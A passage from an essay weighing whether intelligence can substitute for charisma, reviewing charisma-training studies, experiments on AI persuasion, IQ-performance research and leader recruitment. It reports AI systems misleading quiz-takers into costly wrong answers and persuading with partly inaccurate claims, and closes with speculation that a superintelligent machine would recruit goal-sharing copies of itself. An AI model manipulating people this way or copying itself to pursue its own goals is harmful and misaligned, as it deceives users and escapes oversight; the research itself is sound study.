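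A separate group of 135 students rated the speeches, and none of them saw the same speaker twice. Speakers who used more of the tactics got better ratings on every measure. Using the tactics one standard deviation more went with ratings that were 0.49 standard deviations higher for seeming like a leader, 0.45 for competence, 0.37 for influence, 0.33 for liking and 0.25 for trust.

Across the two experiments, Antonakis and colleagues estimate that training raised charisma by an average of 0.62 standard deviations. They equate this to about 65 per cent of trained people scoring above the median, against 35 per cent of untrained people. The gain is useful, but it would not turn most shy managers into great orators. The experiments measured impressions and did not test whether teams worked better.

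FORRT's replication database entry *Can Charisma Be Taught?* lists a 2026 replication by Klüser and colleagues as "mixed". Leaders again used more of the tactics after training, and the tactics generally improved followers' opinions of the leaders, but the effects did not appear on every measure. The evidence that people can learn the behaviour is therefore stronger than the evidence about what it achieves.

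### Faces, rooms and voices

The second experiment compared the same speakers before and after training, so differences in their faces cannot explain the improvement. But lasting differences between speakers still affected their ratings after the researchers controlled for tactics and communication skills. Those differences include looks, dress, sex and personal style, so the experiment does not measure how much looks alone contributed.

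Surroundings also affect how people perceive a leader. *Beyond the Emptiness Machine* (Gerpott and Schyns, 2025) reviews research on physical cues and leadership. In one study, awe-inspiring settings, such as grand lecture halls and offices with wide views, made leaders seem more charismatic, especially those not already known for charisma. In another, the background of a video call affected how competent and authoritative a leader seemed, even when viewers knew it was fake.

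These results are encouraging for an imitator, because anyone can choose a background. A person can also choose their clothes and camera angle, though not their height. A machine that appears only on screens has more freedom because it can generate any face and voice. But if it has to walk into a room and shake hands, it needs a body, which it can't get by thinking better in the moment.

The evidence on voice is thinner. Antonakis and colleagues coded an animated voice as one of three non-verbal tactics and did not report its effect separately. In their unadjusted figures, the verbal tactics correlated at 0.24 with how much a speaker seemed like a leader, and the three non-verbal tactics together correlated at 0.10. Delivery could still be important, because the coders recorded only whether a speaker used a tactic appropriately, so an adequate voice and a thrilling one counted the same.

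### Performing in real time

Even an agent with a suitable voice and body might know what works but fail to do it when it matters. Drama critics can explain what a good actor does, but few of them can act. In conversation, a speaker has to notice a frown, work out what caused it and respond while continuing to talk. Most people have thought of the right reply only after the conversation was over.

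The business students' speeches did not test live interaction, because the students had weeks to prepare and nobody interrupted them. The managers' colleagues rated them on months of ordinary work, which presumably included plenty of awkward conversations. Training helped the managers too, but less than it helped the students. The managers had also spent far less time training, so the comparison cannot show that live interaction is harder to learn.

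People who know how charismatic people behave still have to practise until they can do the same without thinking about each gesture. Intelligence can help them choose what to practise, but they still need to spend hours doing it. A fast machine might need less practice, because it could consider many replies in the time a person takes to draw breath. But speed alone would not ensure that it chose the best reply or timed it well.

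### Signals that are costly to fake

Suppose a reputation for ability is worth 10 units of effort to any job candidate. Preparing a brilliant speech takes an able candidate 4 units and a less able one 12. Only the able candidate gains by preparing one, so employers can treat a brilliant speech as a sign of ability. Now suppose a new writing tool reduces the effort to 1 unit for everybody. Both candidates will give brilliant speeches, and employers who notice will stop treating them as a sign of ability.

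An intelligent imitator could do what the writing tool does. The first imitators might do very well, because audiences would still trust the signal. In Antonakis's second experiment, none of the raters suspected that the speakers were putting on an act, although some of the speakers had worried about seeming inauthentic. If imitation became common, the signal would lose much of its value. Metaphors and stories would still keep some of their power, because they also make a message easier to follow and remember, whoever thought of them.

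Other signals are harder to fake. A manager who asks her staff to stay at a struggling factory might invest her own savings in it. This is a risk if she means to keep the factory open, but a certain loss if she secretly plans to close it. More intelligence would not reduce that loss. She could forge a record of the investment instead, but that would work only if nobody checked.

Signals can also fail because they look deliberate. Gerpott and Schyns describe research in which employees were more willing to invest in a relationship with a co-worker after glimpsing the co-worker's private life on a video call, provided the glimpse seemed accidental. A skilled imitator could stage such a glimpse but would have to keep the staging secret, whereas a fake background can work even on people who know it is fake.

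### Does modelling a person require a human brain?

People understand one another partly by using their own minds as models. Someone who sees a friend prick her finger may almost feel the pain himself, and he can guess what would please her by imagining himself in her place. A sceptic can argue that no computer could match this ability with a reasonable amount of computing power, because it would have to simulate a brain, while a person already has one that works much like his friend's.

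Predicting something doesn't always require a copy of it, though the sceptic is right that similarity helps. Insurers forecast how many drivers will crash next year without simulating any driver's thoughts. A playwright can make an audience cry without knowing anything about the individuals in it. Empathy also misleads people when the other person is very different from them.

A more specific reply is based on ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's statements into questions. People confided in it even though it had no real model of them. If such a simple program could get people to open up, a system that had studied ELIZA and practised on many conversations should do better.

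ELIZA is good evidence that people will supply much of a relationship themselves. It is weaker evidence about charisma, since confiding in a listener is different from following a leader, for example by accepting a pay cut when asked. Experiments that measure how far AI systems change people's opinions and behaviour are a better test.

### One appeal from three people

Imagine a factory that will close unless its workers accept a 10 per cent pay cut for a year. Three people appeal to the workers in exactly the same words: each explains the accounts, compares the factory to a ship in a storm, and promises to repay the money when orders recover.

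An unknown writer puts it in a leaflet. The workers can follow the reasoning, they remember the storm, and they can check the figures if they have access to the order book. But they have no particular reason to believe the promise.

A trained speaker hired for the day reads the same text in the canteen. More people listen to the end, and many leave thinking she is competent. Her delivery may make the promise sound more sincere, but the workers know she will be gone tomorrow.

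The third person is the production manager. In the last slump she cut her own pay first, and she repaid everyone on the day she had promised. She reads badly and loses her place twice. Many workers agree anyway, because they most want to know whether the firm will keep its word, and she kept her promise last time.

If the unknown writer were far more intelligent, he could improve the leaflet, but he still wouldn't have the manager's past. He could build his own standing by making promises and keeping them, but keeping a one-year promise would still take a year. He could ask the manager to read out his text, but that would work only if she agreed with it. He could forge her signature, and the workers might believe him until one of them asked her about it.

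He could also make trust in the firm unnecessary. If the firm put the repayment money into an account it could not touch, under a contract the workers could enforce, they would need to trust only the bank and the courts. This would solve the problem without imitating charisma, provided the firm had the money.

The substitution claim allows such solutions because it is about the effects of charisma, not charismatic behaviour. Antonakis and colleagues distinguish charisma from influence through rewards, coercion or expertise. The contract influences people through rewards, and it could win as many signatures as the manager's speech.

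But besides getting signatures, charisma also makes followers devoted and loyal to the leader's cause. Workers who agreed for the manager's sake might stay late to finish an order, or talk a colleague out of leaving. A contract could offer them pay for staying late, but it would be much harder to write one that made them want to stay.

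## What do experiments on AI persuasion show about imitating charisma?

Current AI systems are in much the same position as the unknown writer of the factory leaflet. They write fluently, but in most experiments they have no face, no reputation and no history with the people they address. These experiments therefore mainly test words, one of the four parts of charisma, rather than delivery, body or standing.

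### Debaters and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems against the toughest human opponents so far. Participants rated their agreement with a statement about UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system that argued for it, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. For each group of human persuaders, the table shows how many points further they moved opinion than the control conversation did, and how much further the AI systems moved it than they did.

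| Persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Every human group except the ordinary workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and spent about eight hours on paid research. Coaching let them practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written at any point. After coaching, they used more facts, but their persuasiveness rose by only about 1 point, which could be due to chance. Among participants who had opposed the statement, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34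 per cent across the human groups.

Another experiment, with 2,888 participants, measured donations. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children asked participants to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

### Charm or facts?

The AI systems sent an average of 294 words per message in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This suggests that the AI's advantage over some of the world's best debaters came from writing more and faster.

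Much of the extra text consisted of factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. Under the restriction, participants' ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much they had learned fell most. Ratings of how well it understood them fell by about half as much, and participants found the restricted AI more human. This is what we would expect if the AI was persuading people by argument rather than charm. However, the restriction changed the length, the delay and the number of claims together, so we cannot tell which mattered most.

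The researchers also chose the AI's style, instructing it to rely on information because of an earlier and much larger study. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, each given one of eight instructions. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models moved opinions less than that when told to present the issue in terms of the listener's moral values, or to use "deep canvassing", in which the speaker draws out the listener's own experiences. Both approaches resemble charismatic tactics such as expressing moral conviction and voicing what the group feels, though the models may have carried them out badly.

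In 71 per cent of the human conversations in the 2026 experiments, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, values or sympathetic listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others.

The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. In the 2026 experiments, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. In the 2025 study, 62 per cent of the claims made by a version of GPT-4o released that March were accurate when it was told to use information, compared with 78 per cent otherwise. Telling a model to invent facts made it no more persuasive, so lying did not seem to help in itself. Few participants could have checked 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, and they may have taken the amount of evidence as a sign of a strong case.

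Facts seem less important for getting people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Talking to a persuasive AI, rather than one that discussed a neutral topic, raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Presenting facts about the issue was the least effective of eight strategies, adding 16.2 points. The most effective strategy, which let the model combine methods such as emotional appeals, appeals to the person's identity and help with making a concrete plan, added 23.7. The strategies that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause.

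Getting sympathisers to act is closer to what a charismatic leader does than winning an argument with an opponent is. The petition experiments are therefore better evidence than the debates that AI can do something like imitate charisma. But all eight strategies worked fairly well, so we can't say the emotional ones were essential, and the experiments included no human persuaders for comparison.

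In a single written conversation with a stranger, AI systems already change opinions and raise small donations more effectively than skilled people do. The substitution claim looks right in that setting, whether or not the AI is charming.

### Capability, training and tailoring

If persuasion came with general intelligence, more capable models should be more persuasive. The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues offers some support for this. Among models of different sizes given the same conversational training, each tenfold increase in the computing power used to build a model added about 1.8 points to its effect on opinion. Across all the models, the increase was about 1.6 points, and at that rate a gain of 10 points would take about two million times as much computing power.

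Among models that companies had trained by their own methods, the study found no reliable relationship between size and persuasiveness. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be equally large, differed by 3.5 points. The more persuasive version also beat GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were both probably much larger.

The researchers also tried training aimed specifically at persuasion. At each turn a model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, chose the one it predicted would change the participant's mind most. This added 2.3 points for openly available models but only about 0.6 for models that companies had already trained extensively. It raised the score of a small model that could run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o.

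Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that training and prompting are likely to matter more to persuasiveness than model size. Their figures support this but do not show that persuasive skill is independent of general ability. A version of GPT-4o chose the small model's replies, so the small model had help from a much larger one. OpenAI has not disclosed what changed between the two versions of GPT-4o, and the change may not have been aimed at persuasion. Size is also only a rough guide to capability. The safest conclusion is that general ability helps, but the most capable model need not be the most persuasive.

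Good speakers adapt to their listeners, and many people expected AI to be dangerous mainly because it could do this for millions at once. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that messages ChatGPT had tailored to people's psychological profiles influenced them more than untailored ones. The evidence from debates is less clear. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate a human or GPT-4, and gave some opponents personal details such as the participant's age group or education. Excluding ties, GPT-4 with personal details was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4 per cent of the time.

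This result did not show that the personal details made the difference, because GPT-4 might have won without them. The original paper reported that they did help, but in *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported a calculation error. The corrected estimate still favours GPT-4 with the details over GPT-4 without them, but the difference is no longer statistically significant. In the much larger 2025 study, personalisation added an average of 0.43 points, and no method added more than 1 point. So the systems seem to succeed by supplying many arguments, and tailoring adds little. A skilled speaker may learn more about an audience by watching faces than a model can from a list of personal details, but these experiments did not test that.

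### When people know that the speaker is a machine

Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants in the debater and canvasser experiments whether they were talking to a person or an AI. This matters because charisma depends on how followers see the speaker.

Telling readers whether an AI or a human wrote a short argument seems to make little difference to how much it persuades them. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which messages about policies moved readers' views by 9.74 points on average. Some readers saw a label saying that an AI or a human had written the message, and 94.6 per cent of them believed it. The labels had no significant effect on how far readers changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it.

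Other experiments have found that labeling a message as AI-written does have an effect. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one in which people found arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI, especially compared with a human expert. In another, people who learned that an AI had written some advice thought its source less competent, but were just as willing to use or share the advice. A label may therefore lower people's opinion of the speaker more than it weakens the argument. That would be a much more serious problem for a system that relies on admiration than for one that persuades by supplying facts.

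Research on empathy shows a similar split. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) asked 556 people to compare replies to descriptions of personal experiences. The participants rated the AI's replies as more compassionate than those written by humans, including trained crisis responders, even when they knew who had written each reply. But the participants were not the people who had described the experiences.

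The label mattered more for medical advice. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated advice as more empathic and more reliable when they believed a human rather than an AI had written it. Both differences were a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. Advice credited to a human and an AI together was rated no better than advice credited to an AI alone.

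People may also prefer a human even when they think the machine's words are better, as *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports. One possible explanation is that a friend who listens for an hour gives up that hour, which is evidence that she cares. A machine can produce a kinder reply without giving up anything the recipient would notice. If this is right, people will still prefer a human even if the machine's wording improves.

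### Persuading people against their own interests

Some sceptics accept that AI can change opinions but doubt that it can make people do things that harm them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest or at forecasting political events. They argued that outcomes in both areas are partly unpredictable and that skilled people already perform close to the best possible level.

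They also criticised experiments in which people lose little or nothing by being persuaded. People lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and they often give to charity without much persuasion. The debates and the £1 donations therefore don't refute their prediction. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61.1 per cent of people in the most effective condition chose a sponsored book, against the 20 per cent expected by chance. This doesn't refute the prediction either, because a sponsored book may be as good a purchase as any other.

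In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to questions with two options. On each question, a persuader, either a paid human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for the right or the wrong answer. When arguing for the wrong answer, Claude succeeded in persuading people 45.7 per cent of the time and the humans 35.4 per cent. People answering alone were right 70.2 per cent of the time, compared with 62.4 per cent when a human tried to mislead them and 55.1 per cent when Claude did.

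These people lost money by listening to Claude, but they thought they were choosing the right answer. Misleading someone about a fact is different from persuading her to give up something she knows she values. Claude's opponents were ordinary online participants, not trained persuaders. Another model, DeepSeek v3, was also better than the humans at misleading people, but had no significant advantage overall.

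Strictly, the prediction remains untested. The reasoning behind it looks weaker than it did in 2025, because the AI moved opinions about one and a half times as far as elite debaters did. If debate champions were close to the limit of human persuadability, this should not have been possible. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that self-interest creates a barrier to persuasion that is absent when the subject is policy, and that more facts will not overcome it. To settle this, an experiment would have to ask people to risk something like their savings or their jobs, and few ethics committees would approve that.

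They could also object that the humans should have had better tools, since they compare AI with people who have at least simple automated help. The gap might have been narrower if the debaters had been able to paste in prepared text. But if the debaters had used an AI to write their replies, any improvement would have been as much evidence of the AI's persuasive ability as of their own.

### Loyalty, groups and rivals

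A charismatic leader can keep followers for decades, but the persuasive effects in these experiments mostly faded within months. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the original conversation. A single conversation is not a fair test of loyalty, though, and the researchers leave open whether repeated conversations would have a more lasting effect.

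Repeated contact can also damage a persuader's standing. In the quiz experiment, people at first followed Claude's advice about 13 points more often than they followed a human's, but this lead shrank by about 1 point with each further question. It shrank mainly when Claude argued for wrong answers. People who had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it followed its later advice less often, but the same experience with a human persuader made no clear difference. Liu and colleagues had told the persuaders to argue for the wrong answer about half the time, so an honest AI might have kept or increased its lead.

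All these experiments also dealt with people one at a time. When a leader fills a stadium, each supporter sees thousands of others who agree, and the leader may then persuade them to strike or march together. An AI could talk privately to far more people than fit in a stadium, but they would not automatically see one another or trust one another to turn up. Evidence that an AI can change people's minds therefore doesn't show that it could organise them.

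Real campaigns also have opponents, whereas participants in the debates could argue with the AI but had nobody else trying to win them over. If two candidates used equally persuasive systems, their effects might largely cancel out, or the candidate whom voters already trusted might have the advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that AI's lead over strangers may not extend to persuaders whom the audience knows and trusts. The experiments didn't include persuaders of this kind, such as the factory's production manager.

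## Can charisma achieve as much by recruiting other people's intelligence?

A charismatic person can recruit whoever has the ability that a problem requires, so charisma seems able to solve as many problems as intelligence can. John F. Kennedy promised that Americans would land on the Moon, though he could not have designed the rocket or calculated its route. He persuaded Congress to pay for the work, and engineers solved those problems. If a leader can obtain solutions this way, it hardly matters that he could not have found them himself.

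On this argument, engineering problems need engineers, but the person who wants a solution doesn't have to be one. The argument also works in reverse, because a clever person with a dull voice can hire an actor. So we need to know how well each kind of recruitment works. Kennedy's case doesn't help much, because he had a president's authority and the government's money as well as charisma. A fair test would vary charisma while holding pay and authority constant.

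### What a charismatic speech is worth

In *Just Words?* (2021), Antonakis, d'Adda and colleagues ran such a test with Birmingham Children's Hospital, which needed about 30,000 fundraising letters put into envelopes before Christmas 2013. A temporary employment agency hired the workers, who did not know they were in a study. They came in small groups to learn the task, heard a five-minute speech about why it mattered, took the materials home and returned the finished envelopes the next day.

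The same professional actor gave some groups a standard speech and others a charismatic one with similar content. The standard speech used charismatic verbal tactics 16 times in 41 sentences, and the charismatic speech used them 44 times in 48. Both sets of workers earned a flat £28.40. A third set heard the standard speech and also earned 12p for each envelope after the first 220, which was about the largest bonus the researchers expected to pay for itself.

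| Speech and pay | Workers | Average envelopes | Increase | Cost per envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard speech, flat wage | 35 | 230.9 | – | 12.3p |
| Charismatic speech, flat wage | 41 | 271.2 | 17.4% | 10.5p |
| Standard speech, bonus | 30 | 277.7 | 20.2% | 13.4p |

The charismatic speech produced almost as much extra work as the bonus, and the researchers found no loss of quality. But the workers heard the speeches in only 15 groups, which makes the result less certain. After allowing for this, the researchers calculated that if the two speeches were equally effective, a difference between them at least this large would arise by chance about one time in eighteen.

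In the laboratory, Antonakis and colleagues showed videos of speeches to people who then played a game in groups of four. In each of ten rounds, players chose how much money to keep and how much to put into a fund that benefited the whole group. A charismatic speech raised contributions by about 19 per cent when people watched it together, but the effect varied considerably across experiments. In a separate study, the researchers added charismatic tactics to written messages between players, which made no difference to contributions.

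These experiments show that charisma can make people work harder, but this only partly supports the recruitment argument. The envelope workers had taken the job before they heard the speech, and the work required care rather than insight. An inspiring speech may not help a mathematician who is stuck on a proof.

In the Birmingham experiment, intelligent people also recruited charisma. Academics who had studied charismatic tactics designed the speech and hired an actor to deliver it, so the charisma was partly a product of their intelligence.

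### Test scores, work and income

If intelligence helps with every kind of problem, people who score well on mental tests should do better at most jobs. They do, but the relationship looks weaker than it once did. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reduced the estimate to 0.31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) found a correlation of 0.22 in studies from this century.

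If ability and performance are both normally distributed, a correlation of 0.51 means that 67 per cent of people with above-average ability perform better than average. The figure is 60 per cent for a correlation of 0.31 and 57 per cent for 0.22. We would expect 50 per cent if we knew nothing about people's ability.

The first reduction came from a change in a statistical correction. A firm can compare test scores with performance only for people it hired. If it hires only high scorers, its employees will differ little in ability, and the correlation between scores and performance will be lower among them than among all the applicants. Researchers had therefore adjusted the figures upwards. But in a later article, Sackett and colleagues explain that about 80 per cent of the studies tested existing employees, whom firms had almost never chosen by that test. Most of these studies needed little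 adjustment, but earlier researchers had given them a large one. Critics reply that such studies sometimes need a large adjustment. Sackett and colleagues agree that this is possible but think the necessary conditions are too unusual to affect the average much.

One suggested reason for the further fall this century is that fewer people work in factories and more work in teams. Employers now judge people partly on how well they cooperate, which depends less on the abilities that tests measure. Ability has long been a much better predictor of how well people learn, at university or in job training, although nobody has rechecked those figures for the same error. That fits a modest version of the range claim, in which intelligence helps people acquire many skills and other traits affect how well they use them.

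Income also rises with test scores, but researchers have found different patterns among the highest earners. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, studied 59,000 Swedish men who had taken a compulsory test for military service. Men who earned more had higher average scores up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, the average stayed at about one standard deviation above the mean, or an IQ of 115, and the top 1 per cent scored slightly worse than the men just below them. Occupational prestige showed a similar but weaker pattern. According to Linköping University (2023), differences in prestige among professions such as accountants, doctors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to cognitive ability.

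In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, a preliminary draft, Terviö (2023) looked for the same plateau in Finland, where the army also tests most young men. The Finnish and Swedish results were very similar for the lower 90 per cent of earners. Above that, the Swedish scores levelled off, while the Finnish scores rose faster than before. Terviö could not explain the difference. The plateau may be specific to Sweden or to one of the two datasets, so it is weak evidence that intelligence stops mattering among top earners generally.

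The Finnish army also asks conscripts 218 yes-or-no questions about personality traits such as self-confidence and motivation to lead. These scores rose with income in much the same way as the cognitive scores. Self-reported confidence is very different from charisma, but the result suggests that cognitive tests are not unusual in predicting success.

Income can also be a poor guide to problem-solving power, because people who solve problems often earn only a small share of the value they create for others. Patents are a more direct measure. Terviö cites Finnish research in which about 7 per cent of men with the highest score in visual and spatial reasoning were inventors, compared with less than 1 per cent of men below the median. Many patented inventions are unimportant, but the gap between high and low scorers is much larger than we would expect from the figures for job performance.

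### Leaders who are too clever for their followers

Intelligent people are also somewhat more likely to become leaders and to do well as leaders. Judge, Colbert and Ilies combined 151 samples in *Intelligence and leadership* (2004) and found a correlation of 0.27. It was higher when researchers measured intelligence by other people's impressions rather than written tests. Seeming clever may help someone lead, or people may assume that their leaders are clever. Either way, part of the correlation depends on how other people see the leader, as charisma does.

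In 1985 the psychologist Dean Simonton proposed that a leader can be too intelligent for a group. He assumed that people can understand a leader up to about one standard deviation more intelligent than they are, but that beyond this the leader's plans and vocabulary become hard to follow. People more intelligent than the leader can criticise him and compete with him. The best-placed leader therefore has many people just below him in intelligence and few above.

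Let *x* be the leader's distance above the group's average in standard deviations, and Φ(*x*) the share of a normal distribution below *x*. Simonton's measure of potential influence is then:

[Φ(*x*) − Φ(*x* − 1)] − [1 − Φ(*x*)]

The first bracket is the share of the group who are less intelligent than the leader but can follow him. The second is the share who are more intelligent. The table gives both for a group with an average IQ of 100.

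| Leader's IQ | Less intelligent but can follow | More intelligent | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34% | 50% | −16 |
| 115 | 34% | 16% | 18 |
| 118 | 31% | 12% | 19 |
| 130 | 14% | 2% | 11 |
| 145 | 2% | 0.1% | 2 |

The formula peaks at *x* = 0.5 + ln 2, or about 1.2 standard deviations above the group's average. A leader with an IQ of 145 has almost no rivals, but hardly anyone can follow him.

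Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, tested the theory on 379 middle managers, most of them at seven multinational companies. The managers took an intelligence test, and their subordinates, colleagues and bosses rated how they led. The researchers assumed that the average subordinate had an IQ of about 106, so they expected managers with an IQ of about 124 to be rated best. Ratings actually peaked at about 120. They clearly declined above 128, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. Raters saw less good leadership from the cleverest managers, but not more harmful behaviour, such as neglecting their staff.

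These ratings measure how managers seemed to others, and a manager who seems remote may still make good decisions. Antonakis told the University of Lausanne that a very high IQ should be less of a problem in strategic roles, where people judge a leader mainly by results. Simonton's work on American presidents somewhat supports this distinction. The more intellectually brilliant presidents performed better in office, but the brightest won their elections by the narrowest margins.

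Among these managers, the ratings did not keep rising with intelligence, which counts against the idea that every increase in intelligence makes people better at winning followers. It does not refute the substitution claim, because Simonton assumes that clever leaders either don't simplify what they say or sound condescending when they do. A sufficiently intelligent agent might learn to explain a difficult plan simply without annoying anyone.

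### Why physicists do not run the world

A simple calculation shows how intelligence could contribute substantially to power even though, as Dwarkesh Patel observes, physicists are not running the world.

Suppose intelligence and power correlate at 0.3, close to the figure for leadership, and follow a joint normal distribution. Suppose also that intelligence really is one of the causes of power. Measured in standard deviations:

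power = 0.3 × intelligence + 0.954 × everything else

"Everything else" includes charisma, ambition, family and luck, and is independent of intelligence. Only about 1 person in 32,000 is at least four standard deviations above average in power. At four standard deviations, people's average intelligence is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, an IQ of about 118, which is lower than many physicists would score.

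Yet intelligence greatly improves a person's chances in this model. Someone with an IQ of 130 has about a 1 in 5,500 chance of reaching that level of power, 13 times the chance of someone with an IQ of 100 (about 1 in 73,000). But the most powerful people are not the most intelligent, because almost all of them also needed an extraordinary amount of everything else.

The same reasoning applies to charisma. If it also correlated with power at 0.3, the most powerful people would be only moderately charismatic on average, but that would not make charisma useless.

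The calculation assumes that intelligence causes power, so it is not evidence for that claim. Rich parents, for example, could raise both a child's test scores and her chances of gaining power. The model also predicts that average intelligence rises with power at a steady rate. If the Swedish plateau is real and general, something else must explain it, such as inherited advantages that matter more at the top.

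### Authority, trust and groups

Patel has a better argument than the one about how few physicists are powerful. He thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy are misleading guides to power because their designers built them to reward strategic reasoning and little else. Outside games, he argues, power comes mostly from the authority and trust needed to get many people to work together. Donald Trump can direct the American government because hundreds of millions of people consider it legitimate, and he would lose most of this power if they stopped believing this.

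Patel's argument supports the idea that a person can solve problems by recruiting other people's intelligence, but it doesn't show that the recruiting depends on charisma. A president has what Weber called legal authority, so even a dull president can order engineers to build a rocket. Charisma may help someone win the office, but afterwards they can use its authority to get people to cooperate.

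Patel also argues that intelligence does more for groups than for individuals. He relies on Garett Jones, who finds that people's IQ scores are only modestly related to their incomes, while countries' average scores are strongly related to national prosperity. The proposed reason is that a person's intelligence also benefits other people. More intelligent societies cooperate more, save more and can coordinate on products as complicated as semiconductors. Trevithick died poor, but Patel thinks having many people like him helped Britain build an empire.

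A higher correlation for groups than for individuals is weak evidence of spillovers, because averaging removes much of the luck that affects individuals. Suppose intelligence raises only a person's own income, and IQ and income correlate at 0.3 within every group. Across groups of 100 people whose average IQs vary with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, average IQ and average income would correlate at about 0.84 without any spillovers.

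Jones therefore needs a different comparison. In *Hive Mind*, he argues that an extra IQ point in a country's average goes with a much larger percentage rise in income than an extra point in one person's score. Averaging out luck would not produce this difference, but national wealth and good government could. Rich countries can afford better schools, food and medicine, which may raise test scores, and well-governed countries may have both higher incomes and better schools. Critics have also questioned the national averages, because some of those for poor countries come from small samples that may not represent the population.

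Spillovers very likely exist, since anyone can use a steam engine without being able to invent one. Their size is much less certain and is hard to determine by comparing countries. If they are large, studies of individual income underestimate what intelligence achieves. Large spillovers would also explain how recruitment can work so well for a charismatic leader, who benefits from much thinking that other people have already done.

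### The limits of recruitment

Charisma can recruit an ability only if someone already has it. In 1800, even the most charismatic ruler could not have hired a doctor who knew how to make penicillin, because no doctor did. He could have paid clever people to look for new medicines, but any discovery would still have depended on their intelligence.

A charismatic individual can do without much intelligence by using other people's, but a whole population cannot. If everybody on an island were charming and nobody could do mathematics, they would never prove a theorem, because their leaders would have no mathematicians to inspire. An island of mathematicians without charm could prove theorems, although they might find it hard to agree on which bridge to build. Charisma can direct people's problem-solving ability and encourage them to use more of it, but they must have some to begin with.

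The leader also has to recognise the right recruits. A king who knows no chemistry may struggle to tell a chemist from a confident fraud. Sackett and colleagues find that the best methods for choosing employees are mostly specific to the job, such as tests of job knowledge, samples of the work and interviews with fixed questions. Someone who understands the job has to write the questions and judge the answers. The king could ask an expert to do this, but he would have the same difficulty choosing that expert.

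A track record can sometimes solve this problem. The king doesn't need to understand bridges to see that a builder's last five are still standing. This works badly when results take decades or depend heavily on luck, as with advice about war. Even the interviews with fixed questions, which had the highest average correlation with job performance (0.42), are much less predictive in some settings than in others. In most settings the true correlation lies somewhere between 0.18 and 0.66. An intelligent recruiter has an advantage because she can check more of the work herself.

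Recruits also have their own goals. A chemist can sell a formula to a rival, and a successful general can take the throne. Simonton's theory suggests that very clever recruits would be especially hard to lead. If the ideal leader is about 18 IQ points above the group's average, a team averaging 130 would respond best to someone with an IQ of about 148, which is far above that of a charming leader of ordinary intelligence.

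However, the theory leaves out charisma itself, which might make up for the difference. Charisma can produce loyalty that money doesn't, so a devoted chemist may refuse a rival's higher offer. We can't learn how often this happens from the Birmingham experiment, because its workers needed to stay motivated for only one day.

### Recruiting copies

A machine might avoid some of these limits by recruiting copies of itself. Dwarkesh Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary business, rather than a single AI to outthink the world. One reader of his essay replied that a single AI is already a collective, because it can copy itself and share what it has learned. Another argued that a superintelligent machine would prefer copies of itself to other helpers, since the copies would share its goals.

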